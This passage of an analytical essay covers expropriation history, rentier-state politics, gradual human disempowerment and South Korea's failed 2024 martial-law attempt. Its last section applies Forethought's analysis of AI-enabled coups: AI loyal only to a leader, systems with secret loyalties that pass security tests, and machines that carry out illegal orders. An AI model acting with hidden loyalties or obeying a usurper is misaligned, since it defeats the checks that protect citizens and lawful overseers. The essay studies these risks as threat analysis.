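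Russia gives some support to both Assadi and Borretti. Peasants stopped producing a surplus when the state took it, as Assadi's argument predicts. But landlords had mostly lived on rent, and farming returned to its 1913 level without them by 1924–25, after the state changed how it treated the people who grew the grain. The case of the samurai's stipends is similar, since Japan's economy did not need warriors to live on taxes. Seizure did much more lasting harm to output when it discouraged people who produced something than when it hit people who only collected an income. If AI did all the work, every human owner would only be collecting an income. Borretti therefore seems to have the better argument about human owners, provided that the machines really are indifferent to who owns them.

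Assadi and Borretti disagree about that condition. Assadi imagines many AI systems with their own goals and property, which might, like the peasants, stop investing if they saw others lose everything. In Borretti's example, the machines have no goals of their own and obey whoever sits on the board. If some systems were obedient and others held property, a government could confiscate the obedient ones with little economic harm, but confiscating the others' property would risk making them stop investing.

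It also matters whose orders an obedient AI would follow. Clerks at Russia's State Bank refused for weeks to release money to the Bolsheviks, who got it by sending armed men. Scott Alexander hopes AIs will follow national law. Such an AI might carry out a nationalization that parliament had passed but refuse one that a general had merely announced. The machines Borretti describes accept the new board regardless of how it gained control. Whether real systems would do the same depends on how their makers train them and on who can retrain them later.

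Another weakness in Assadi's conclusion is that expropriation made Russia much poorer without removing the people who ordered it. The Bolsheviks won the civil war with output at about 40 percent of its old level, and their party ruled until 1991. Markevich and Harrison compare the damage with the Confederacy's in the American Civil War, except that in Russia the winners suffered it. As Olson's reasoning would suggest, fear of ruin did little to restrain rulers fighting to stay in power.

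Borretti is less convincing when he says that the rich have little political power. British landowners used their seats in Parliament to delay heavy taxes for decades, and Japan's daimyo got good terms because the government needed their cooperation. Today's owners also include pension funds with millions of members, and many of the officials who would carry out a seizure own shares. These people would have good reason to resist, at least in the early years, while their consent still mattered. Borretti's argument is stronger for a later period, when machines already fight and govern.

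He also expects that a government that expropriated the shareholders would soon lose control of what it had taken. People sleep, and they think far more slowly than AI, so in a conflict the states that leave more decisions to machines would beat those that wait for people to decide. Officials would end up choosing from options that AI had drawn up. This part of his argument is more speculative, because it assumes that rival states never agree to keep people in charge.

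### Who would build the next factory?

A seized factory eventually wears out, and an owner who has just lost one will not build another, so someone else has to pay for the replacement.

After 1929 Stalin's government financed huge investments in industry by holding down consumption and moving labour and food out of the villages. Consumption per person fell by about 14 percent between 1930 and 1932, and famine killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people. Income then grew quickly from 1933 to 1937, but by Markevich and Harrison's estimate this only brought the Soviet Union back to about where its pre-1913 growth would have taken it. State ownership could evidently support rapid growth, though people suffered terribly for it, and the record doesn't show that it did better than private owners would have.

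An automated economy would make this kind of financing easier. In the 1930s, every ton of grain the government spent on industry was a ton people could not eat. If robots build robots, a government can use part of their output to make more of them without taking anything from people or needing to borrow from private savers.

Soviet managers could spend more than their factories earned because the state covered the losses. This led to shortages, and peasants who could find nothing to buy stopped selling food. Private investors lose their own money when they misjudge demand, which limits such mistakes. AI planners might allocate resources better than Soviet ministries did, but they could also spend efficiently on things that nobody outside the government wants.

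The danger for investors is greatest before automation is complete, because they must pay for machines that a government may later take. Suppose a data centre costs 100, earns 30 a year for five years and then becomes obsolete. At an interest rate of 8 percent, those earnings are worth about 120 today, so the data centre is worth building. If each year there is a 10 percent chance that the government seizes it before that year's earnings arrive, the earnings are worth only about 90 today, and a careful investor will build elsewhere or not at all.

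So seizure can destroy wealth without interrupting any work, if investors see it coming. A government that will one day be able to take machines without loss to itself has the same commitment problem as the Stuart kings. Foreign lenders also remember past losses, and the Soviet offer of 1926 shows that the Soviet government wanted new credit badly enough to discuss the old debt. But the danger of seizure deters only investors who take it seriously, and millions of people had bought Russian bonds at high prices. A boom in building data centres would therefore be weak evidence that their owners will keep them.

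### How often owners lose everything

Russia might be a rare exception, so it helps to know the base rate, meaning how often shareholders in comparable markets have lost everything. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook* follows 23 national stock markets from 1900. Shareholders lost everything in two of them, Russia after 1917 and China after the communist victory of 1949.

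From this one can estimate a hazard rate, the chance that something which has lasted until now ends in the next year. In the 120 years to the end of 2019, 21 markets survived throughout, Russia's lasted about 17 years and China's about 49. Together that makes 2,586 years of exposure, so the hazard rate is 2 divided by 2,586, or about 0.08 percent a year. If h is the hazard rate and it stays constant, the chance of a total loss within n years is

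$$P = 1-(1-h)^n$$

which comes to about 7 percent over a century.

If AI caused a century's worth of political shocks in ten years, an investor would face the same 7 percent risk of total loss within a single decade. The annual risk would be nearly 0.8 percent, about ten times the historical rate, but the investor would still have a 93 percent chance of avoiding a total loss.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only two losses, which are consistent with a true risk of anywhere from about 1 to 24 percent a century. The 23 markets also exclude Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, where communist governments nationalized industry after the Second World War. Adding them would bring the count to six losses in 27 markets and raise the estimated risk to about 19 percent a century.

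This is an example of survivorship bias, which means judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. Markets that lasted leave long, tidy records, so researchers can study them more easily than markets that closed. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) tried to correct for this by collecting share prices from 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares gained 4.3 percent a year after inflation, excluding dividends, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, an investment grows to about 24 times its original value at the American rate and to less than twice its original value at the median rate. Someone who plans to live on shares after AGI because shares have always done well may be generalizing from the luckiest country.

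Total loss is also the rarest kind of loss, and a base rate that counts only total losses misses large partial ones. German bondholders kept legal title to their bonds during the hyperinflation of 1923 but lost nearly all their money. German and Japanese shareholders lost most of their money in the 1940s but still owned their companies when growth returned.

Political institutions end much more often than stock markets do. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that half of the constitutions written since 1789 could be expected to last no more than about 19 years. At a constant rate, that means 3.6 percent end each year, more than forty times the annual risk for shareholders, and 97 percent would be replaced within a century. The two figures come from different sets of countries, and the stock markets are mostly in rich ones. Many new constitutions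 also leave the same owners and rulers in place, as in nineteenth-century Latin America. Still, people have better historical grounds for expecting their shares to last through a turbulent decade than for expecting their constitution to.

All these rates come from a world in which economies and armies needed people, so they could be too high or too low for a world in which machines replace them. The Russian monarchy fell when hungry workers took to the streets and soldiers refused to fire on them. If machines grew the food and policed the cities, that kind of collapse would be less likely. Owners might then be safer from revolution than they have ever been, though they would be less safe from a government that no longer needed them.

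## Oil states and the political value of work

Every government so far has depended on its people's work. Even the Bolsheviks needed peasants to grow food and soldiers to fight. Some oil exporters depend on it less, because they live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the rentier, who lives on income from ownership rather than work. If people owe their political rights to being useful, rentier states should be less democratic than other countries. That makes them the closest thing available to a test of what AI might do to political institutions.

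### Why rulers shared power

Nearly every state of the past five thousand years was a dictatorship, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) collects explanations for why rulers gave up power they could have kept. In most of them, rulers did so because they needed workers, soldiers and taxes.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the economists who studied Latin America's landowners, argue that elites accept democracy when they fear voters less or fear revolt more. Industry had both effects. Voters in a farming country have good reason to want the land, because it is easy to share out and the people who farm it can carry on without the landlord. A car factory stops working if it is divided up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from some of the things voters wanted, such as schools.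 But industry made revolt a greater threat, because workers crowded into cities could gather quickly outside a palace or stop a whole supply chain with a strike. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's Reform Act of 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

A ruler frightened by a crowd could credibly commit to sharing wealth in later years by granting the vote, because the vote is harder to take back than a promise of cheaper bread once the crowd goes home. Research on mass armies applies the same reasoning to soldiers, who had to risk their lives before they saw any reward. Von Knebel notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, and that people who paid higher taxes for those wars demanded the vote in return. The vote could come long after conscription, however. Nearly all British men gained it in 1918,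 as the First World War was ending, but Japan began conscripting commoners in 1873 and gave all men the vote only in 1925.

Governments can also depend on workers without giving them rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they cannot vote, and the governments can deport any who organize a strike. Work gives people political power only if they can withhold it together and nobody can quickly replace them. AI could therefore end that power while most people still have jobs, once machines can replace anyone who goes on strike.

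In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that automation could remove elites' reasons for accepting democracy. Once machines could do people's work and put down their protests, elites would have little to fear from denying people the vote. They would have more to fear from granting it, because most voters would live on welfare payments, the rich would live on investments with no visible connection to merit, and confiscating those investments would disrupt very little. Garfinkel sees the present as a period between industrialization and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He estimates about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today.

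Part of that estimate rests on history alone, because dictatorship was normal for so long and the democracies of ancient Greece lasted only a couple of centuries. As a reader pointed out to Garfinkel, this is weak evidence until somebody counts how many two-century trends have reversed and how many have continued.

The argument from incentives is stronger, but it seems to conflict with Trammell and Patel, who expect automation to make redistribution easier because it will no longer discourage work. Garfinkel treats much the same fact as a reason for elites to resist democracy. Both could be right, depending on who controls the state when machines take over the work. Voters who already control it could share the wealth with little economic loss. An elite that could still choose whether to allow democracy would have more reason than before to refuse.

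### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil helps dictators survive, because a ruler with oil money can tax people less and spend more on his supporters. Many later studies likewise found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies, a pattern that researchers call the political resource curse. Haber and Menaldo found no sign of this pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011).

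Haber and Menaldo suspected that earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in religion, neighbours and history as well as oil. They therefore asked whether each country became less democratic than before when its own resource income rose. Their data cover up to 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. They measured democracy with each country's yearly Polity score, a standard rating of how democratic a government is, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In their main model, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also plotted 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals separately. Democracy and resource income moved in opposite directions in 8 of them, moved together in 19 and showed no clear pattern in 26.

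Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found an oil curse that begins around 1980. For most of the two centuries there was hardly any oil money to study. Before 1918 no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Four countries did in 1949, and 49 in 2006. Governments outside the West also got little of the money at first, because seven large companies dominated the trade and kept most of the profit. In the 1960s and 1970s almost every oil exporter in the developing world expropriated those companies' local assets, and the seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The seizures thus gave rulers an income that barely depended on their citizens.

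Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and five times as often as those producing at least $500.

Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country plots do not compare oil states with similar countries without oil. If an oil state moves from 20 to 30 on the democracy scale while similar countries without oil move from 20 to 50, its plot shows progress even though it has fallen 20 points behind. Something like this happened after the late 1970s, when democracy spread widely but more slowly in the oil states. The objection does not apply to Haber and Menaldo's model of all 163 countries, which includes countries without oil, so Andersen and Ross's reply to that model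 depends on the break around 1980.

The effect is modest and hard to estimate precisely. With 1980 as the dividing year, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a typical difference between countries in the data, lowers the democracy score by about 1 point over five years. The average score is about 46. With 1984 as the dividing year, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984. They think such averages understate the effect, because their model combines dictatorships and democracies, while other research finds that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies.

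They admit that they cannot prove the nationalizations caused the change. In 2017, Lall filled the gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data with statistically plausible values and also found a negative effect only after the nationalizations. Other economists who used similar data and methods concluded that the post-1980 result was not robust, so the dispute is still open.

Countries with declining oil production provide more direct evidence. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak of production, and ten years after the peak 33 of them had become more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades, so a better measure is the gain relative to the general trend. After fifteen years, that gain averaged 9 percentage points overall, about 13 for countries that peaked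 after 1980, and about 20 for larger producers. However, political turmoil can itself cut oil production, so some of the decline in production may be a result of political change rather than its cause.

The curse has exceptions too. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as stable democracies with plenty of oil, and cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades.

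Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests the reason is that Latin America's rich feared voters would tax them or divide their land, and oil money let governments help the poor without doing either. Income from AI would reassure the rich in this way only if the state owned the machines. If the machines were privately owned, any money for the poor would have to come from their owners, and Garfinkel expects elites to resist in that situation.

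### Oman, Norway and Alaska

Oil income can support very different governments, as a Gulf monarchy, a Nordic democracy and an American state show.

| | Oman | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil income per person per year | just over $8,000 (1995–2014) | about $11,000 (2025) | about $4,000 (2024) |
| Personal income tax | none; 5% on high incomes planned from 2028 | yes, rising with income | none since 1980 |
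| Yearly cash payment to residents | none | none | $1,702 (2024) |
| Who chooses the government | the sultan | voters | voters |
| Large-scale production began | 1967 | 1971 | 1977 |
| Government before oil | absolute monarchy | independent democracy since 1905 | US state since 1959 |

The oil figures are only roughly comparable, because Oman's counts all profits from natural resources and the other two count what the government received.

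Norway already had a parliament, working courts, a critical press and honest officials when it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes Steinar Holden, an economist and former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, who doubts that countries without these advantages could easily copy Norway. The Norwegian state gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and still relies mainly on other taxes, while Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent from oil. Norway invests its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The fund makes no direct payments to citizens, but they elect the parliament that decides how much of it to spend.

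Omanis had no comparable institutions, yet they did far better than the people of Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were long-lived autocracies with about the same resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's sultan did. The sultan paid for schools and clinics, but Omanis had no control over whether he would keep doing so.

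Alaskans have both oil income and a vote. In 1976 they approved a permanent fund for part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature must approve dividends annually like other spending. Residents can vote out politicians who cut the payment, but they have no right to a fixed amount. Alaska is a weak test of the resource curse, though, because the U.S. Constitution would protect Alaskans' right to vote even if the state stopped needing them.

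### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI would put every government in the position of an oil state. They say governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Suppose a child's schooling costs the state $150,000 and adds $300,000 to the taxes the child will later pay. A government that cared only about revenue would still pay for the schooling. If AI did the job the child would have trained for, the schooling would bring in nothing. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but they would have no wages to pay them with, and the state would have no reason to fund schools.

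Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies supplied as large a share of a government's revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Even the richest oil state needs engineers and labourers to extract the oil, officials to run the ministries, and soldiers and police who are willing to obey. It also needs foreign buyers, whose economies depend on people with wages to spend. And because oil runs out or loses its value, rulers have some reason to prepare their citizens for other work. Saudi Arabia, for example, has tried to reform its treatment of women while building up other industries. A fully automated state would need none of these people, and AI would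 not run out. The evidence from oil states therefore probably understates the effect full automation would have on political rights. Nobody can say by how much, because no country in the data has come close to full automation.

The argument is weaker for established democracies, which already pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that democracy may break the curse, and think it is probably necessary for doing so. But they fear that a country that provides a basic income could fall behind its rivals, because it would have to tax AI companies to fund it.

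How far a country falls behind its rivals by supporting its people depends on growth. If it spends 30 percent of its output on support and its economy then grows tenfold, the same support costs only 3 percent of output. Suppose a rival with an economy of the same size spends nothing on its people, reinvests everything and doubles its economy every year, while the generous country grows by 97 percent a year. After ten years the generous country's economy would be about 14 percent smaller than its rival's. That could matter in a close arms race, but it would hardly force a government to let its people starve. The pressure to cut support would be greater if people expected their incomes to keep pace with the economy.

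Without deliberate changes, Drago and Laine foresee at best something like a much richer but more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but people without capital can no longer affect the wider world. Citizens would have an income and perhaps secure titles to their homes, but little control.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Drago and Laine focus mostly on what powerful people and organizations would do once they no longer needed everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone, human or AI, is trying to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want both because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, shopping or striking, and because the systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

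In their account of the economy, people shape both what firms make and how they make it, because consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American national output and pay for work about 60 percent. As AI improves, firms give it jobs and then decisions, such as which supplier to use or where to invest, because keeping people in charge would make them slower than their rivals. The change speeds up because employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AI, and because few people will train for ten years to do a job that may disappear in five. As people's wages shrink, their preferences count for less in the market. They might still live well on dividends or state payments while most economic activity served purposes unrelated to them. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities would become unaffordable.

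Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, which limits the harm they can do. A cult that ruins all its followers, for example, dies out. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most material, a harmful idea could spread without needing people to stay alive or well. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The political danger is that people who rely on AI for news, advice and friendship may find it harder to notice that they are losing influence, or to organize against it.

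AI would first help politicians and officials do their jobs. Legislators might ask it which laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what the existing law means. Courts and ministries could become faster and less corrupt, and elections would go on as before. But voters could not easily judge decisions that their representatives did not understand, and the state would depend less and less on voters' taxes and cooperation.

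Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another can shift the problem between them. If voters made the state redistribute the profits of AI, for example, people who came to live on government payments would be open to pressure from the government and would lose some of the leverage they had as taxpaying workers. The samurai had lived on such payments for centuries when the state decided it could do without them. Redistribution would protect people's incomes only as long as they kept control of the state by some other means.

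*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because data centres need land, electricity and permits, and people who were losing their jobs could vote, sue and protest for years before those tools stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that competition between companies and between countries would defeat such resistance. This would be true only if the leading countries failed to agree on limits.

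The comparison with oil states, which Kulveit and colleagues also use, supports only part of their argument. It suggests that dictators who don't need their people's taxes are harder to remove. It gives much less reason to think that an established democracy would decay, since most democracies that found oil stayed democratic. But those democracies still needed their citizens for nearly everything other than taxes. Property registers and election results would not show whether people are losing influence. To find out, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, and counting how many major company decisions AI makes.

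### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel doubt that people lose all power once nobody needs their work. A group can also have power if it can do damage others want to avoid, and AI might spread that ability widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They note that a worker who demanded $100,000 a year for not releasing a virus would be breaking the law, but that laws are a political choice. They want a system in which ordinary people could do enough harm to demand a say, but not enough to bring down the world. They compare this to how people began going to the gym after they stopped doing heavy work.

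Oman gives them some support, since the sultan did not need his people's taxes but built clinics for them because he feared they would rebel. Boix points out in *AI and democracy* that weapons have also changed the balance between rulers and subjects before. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and Drago and Laine cite evidence that economic inequality then fell.

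But threatening to release a virus is a poor substitute for a strike. A strike gets stronger as more people join, so its strength is a rough measure of how many people object, whereas one person can release a virus without anyone else's support. Unlike a strike, which can end the next day, releasing a virus can't be undone, so a government might not believe the threat, or might believe it and search every house. Most governments would try to disarm their citizens long before they considered bargaining with them.

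Von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed population. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. Defenders of the idea that armed citizens protect democracy reply that a revolt does not have to succeed, as long as it is hard to suppress. AI would probably make suppression easier. Drago and Laine expect surveillance to catch nearly all serious threats early, and think that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

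The switches that Trammell and Ho imagine, which would let citizens shut down machines they own, come closer to replacing the strike. They could be designed so that each person could stop very little and a large shutdown would take millions of people acting together. But a government that controlled the factories could leave the switches out of the next generation of machines. Citizens would have to insist on them while their work, taxes and votes still gave them the power to do so, as Norwegians had secured their parliament and courts before the country found oil.

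## South Korea in December 2024 and coups with AI forces

Oil money can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders. In a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, those soldiers and officials have to decide at once whether to obey. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted a self-coup, in which a leader already in office uses force to escape the limits on his power. It collapsed in six hours. Yoon had to use soldiers and police who served a democracy, whereas the men who seized power in Japan in 1868 had their own domains' armies.

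Yoon was a conservative, and his opponents controlled parliament, the National Assembly. They had proposed 22 motions to impeach officials during his term, by the Constitutional Court's count in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), and were cutting his budget. His approval rating had fallen as low as 17 percent. When Yoon spoke of martial law at a dinner in March 2024, his defence minister objected. By September Yoon had replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, a friend from his high school. At Kim's confirmation hearing, opposition lawmakers asked whether he would recommend martial law. He called the idea out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

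### Six hours

South Korean law requires the cabinet to discuss martial law before the president declares it. On the evening he declared it, Yoon called in 11 ministers for a meeting of about five minutes, and most of those present opposed him. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026) reports that several of them later testified that he had simply told them what he was about to do. At 22:27 Yoon declared martial law on live television. It was the country's first declaration of martial law since 1980.

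The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, so Yoon had to prevent a meeting of 151 or more. Police had closed the Assembly's gates by 23:04. A decree issued at 23:25 banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. It also banned strikes and ordered doctors who had walked out to return to work within 48 hours. Lawmakers climbed the fences, some with help from passers-by. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his own climb.

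Helicopters carrying special forces reached the grounds at about 23:50. Soldiers broke windows and entered the building at 00:36, but staff kept them out of the chamber with piled furniture and fire extinguishers. The session opened at 00:48. At about that time Yoon told two commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. At 01:02 all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The troops began to withdraw nine minutes later.

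Yoon did not lift martial law immediately. He asked his defence minister how many soldiers had gone to the Assembly, was told about 500, and complained that it should have been 1,000. According to prosecutors, he also told a commander that he could declare martial law two or three more times. At 04:27 he announced that he would lift it, and the cabinet agreed three minutes later.

### The people Yoon needed

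At least six parts of the plan depended on somebody else's cooperation.

| What the plan needed | Who had to act | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters in restricted airspace | Capital Defense Command | Refused for 43 minutes because nobody gave the purpose of the flights, then agreed |
| A blockade of the Assembly | National police chief | Ordered it, but many lawmakers got in |
| The whereabouts of politicians to arrest | Police chief and deputy head of intelligence | Did not supply them, by their own accounts |
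| Soldiers inside the chamber | Head of the Special Warfare Command | Told his troops not to go in |
| Seizure of election computers | Counterintelligence troops | Some drove slowly, stopped at rest areas or went to eat noodles |
| Power and water cuts at critical media | National fire chief | Passed the request on, but nobody cut anything |

Few of these people defied Yoon openly. The police chief sealed the Assembly but, by his account, ignored a request to track politicians because there were no warrants. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, sent his soldiers to the Assembly but testified that he withheld live ammunition from individual soldiers and judged the order to drag out lawmakers illegal. Many soldiers did not know where they were going until they were on the way. In its impeachment ruling, the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance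 and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police".

The soldiers' reluctance contributed to the failure, but a better plan might have succeeded with the same soldiers. Yoon ordered them to clear the chamber only when the session was starting, and he sent too few for a building that size. The vote passed with 39 more members than it needed, so the troops could have prevented it without entering the chamber by keeping out 40 more lawmakers.

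Yoon's removal also depended on narrow margins. A first impeachment vote, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. The second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than the two-thirds it required. The Korean judge Hong (2025) explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the decision then went to the Constitutional Court, where only eight of nine seats were filled and removal needed six votes. Two of the eight justices were about to retire. All eight voted for removal on 4 April 2025.

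Officers also had to arrest Yoon, who stayed in his residence. About 200 guards and soldiers turned them away on 3 January 2025, but most did not resist the second attempt on 15 January. If the guards had kept obeying Yoon, the officers would have struggled to carry out the warrant.

### What the courts have decided

A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly and arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon says he only meant to warn the public about the opposition. Prosecutors want the death penalty, the only other sentence the law allows for the leader of an insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). The appeal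 court will rule on 26 January 2027. At the last hearing the former police chief said he regretted not opposing the orders, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

One of Yoon's sentences is already final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law document and using his guards to resist arrest. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence in another case from 30 years to 23, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. That case concerned drones he sent over North Korea's capital in October 2024. The judges found that he had hoped to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

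The rulings on officers matter more for future coups, because soldiers can learn from them what punishment they may face for obeying orders. In September 2026 a court sentenced five commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Kwak received nine years for carrying out the earlier orders, even though he refused the last one.

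In October the same court acquitted eight other officers because prosecutors had not proved intent to subvert the constitution, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄* (Choi [최], 2026) gives the judges' reasons. One brigade commander had received an urgent order to guard election servers so that nobody could remove them, and he might have believed the order was lawful. Another officer had asked his unit's lawyers to review his orders, objected to his superiors several times and told his troops not to enter the building. The prosecutors replied that a court should consider what an officer understood throughout the mission, not only when the first order arrived.

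### Why soldiers watch one another

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why a few hours of hesitation can decide a coup. Singh compiled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in coups in Ghana. He argues that the outcome depends on what soldiers expect one another to do, rather than on which side is stronger or which side more soldiers prefer. Most soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters win if they persuade everyone that they have already won, which is why they so often seize the radio station first.

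Suppose an officer would gain 1 from joining a successful coup, lose 4 from joining a failed one, and also lose 4 if he refused and the coup succeeded. If he thinks the chance of success is p, he does better by joining when

$$p-4(1-p) > -4p$$

which means when p is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. If the plotters could not punish him for refusing, he would join only when p was above 80 percent. The defence minister threatened commanders with punishment three minutes after Yoon's declaration, which by this reasoning could have made them much readier to obey. Long prison terms for officers who obeyed Yoon push the other way. Real officers also care about the law and about hurting civilians, which the calculation leaves out.

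The chance p depends on what other officers do. As with Hume's two rowers, either outcome is stable once everyone expects it. In Spain in 1981, rebel officers held the parliament at gunpoint, but King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution. Most units stayed in their barracks, and the rebels surrendered the next day.

Singh finds that coups led by top commanders succeed most often, because they can use meetings and the chain of command to shape what everyone else expects. Yoon was at the top of that chain, yet he lost control of expectations almost immediately. Television and the internet stayed on, so soldiers could see the crowds and lawmakers, and could see other soldiers hesitating. The vote then gave everyone the same public signal that the operation was over. Peru's president Alberto Fujimori had prepared better when he closed Congress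 in April 1992. The military command backed him publicly, polls showed that most Peruvians approved, and he stayed in power for eight more years.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose dataset political scientists commonly use, counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. In 227 of them, about half, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days. The dataset covers only attempts to remove a sitting leader, so it excludes self-coups like Yoon's. It also excludes plots that were abandoned because the plotters expected to fail, so a random general who considered a coup would have a much lower than 50% chance of success.

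### The same night with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. It describes three ways such AI would make coups easier: leaders could replace people with AI loyal only to them, someone could build AI with secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

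Loyal AI would have removed most of the obstacles in the table. An analyst system that served the president personally would have looked for the politicians without a warrant. A system that cleared flights on his authority would have avoided the 43-minute delay. The first helicopters took about 20 minutes to get there once cleared, so without the delay they might have landed soon after 23:00, before many lawmakers arrived. Being watched would not have deterred machines in the corridor. They might also have carried people out without injuring them, and a president may find that easier to order than a massacre.

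Such machines would not take part in the guessing game that Singh describes, because they would obey one man whether or not others did. Human units would still be watching, and if they saw a capital full of obedient machines, they could conclude that the coup had succeeded. A plotter would therefore not have to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

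In September 2024, opposition politicians predicted martial law, partly because Yoon was putting old schoolmates in command. If an army's AI systems had a secret loyalty hidden in their software, there might be no suspicious appointments to notice. Forethought gives the example of military robots that pass every security test but secretly serve the head of the company that built them. The people formally in command of the robots would not learn until the day of the coup that someone else controlled them.

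Exclusive access to advanced AI would mostly have improved Yoon's planning. A capable AI adviser would have told him either to surround the Assembly before he went on television or to wait because his plan would fail.

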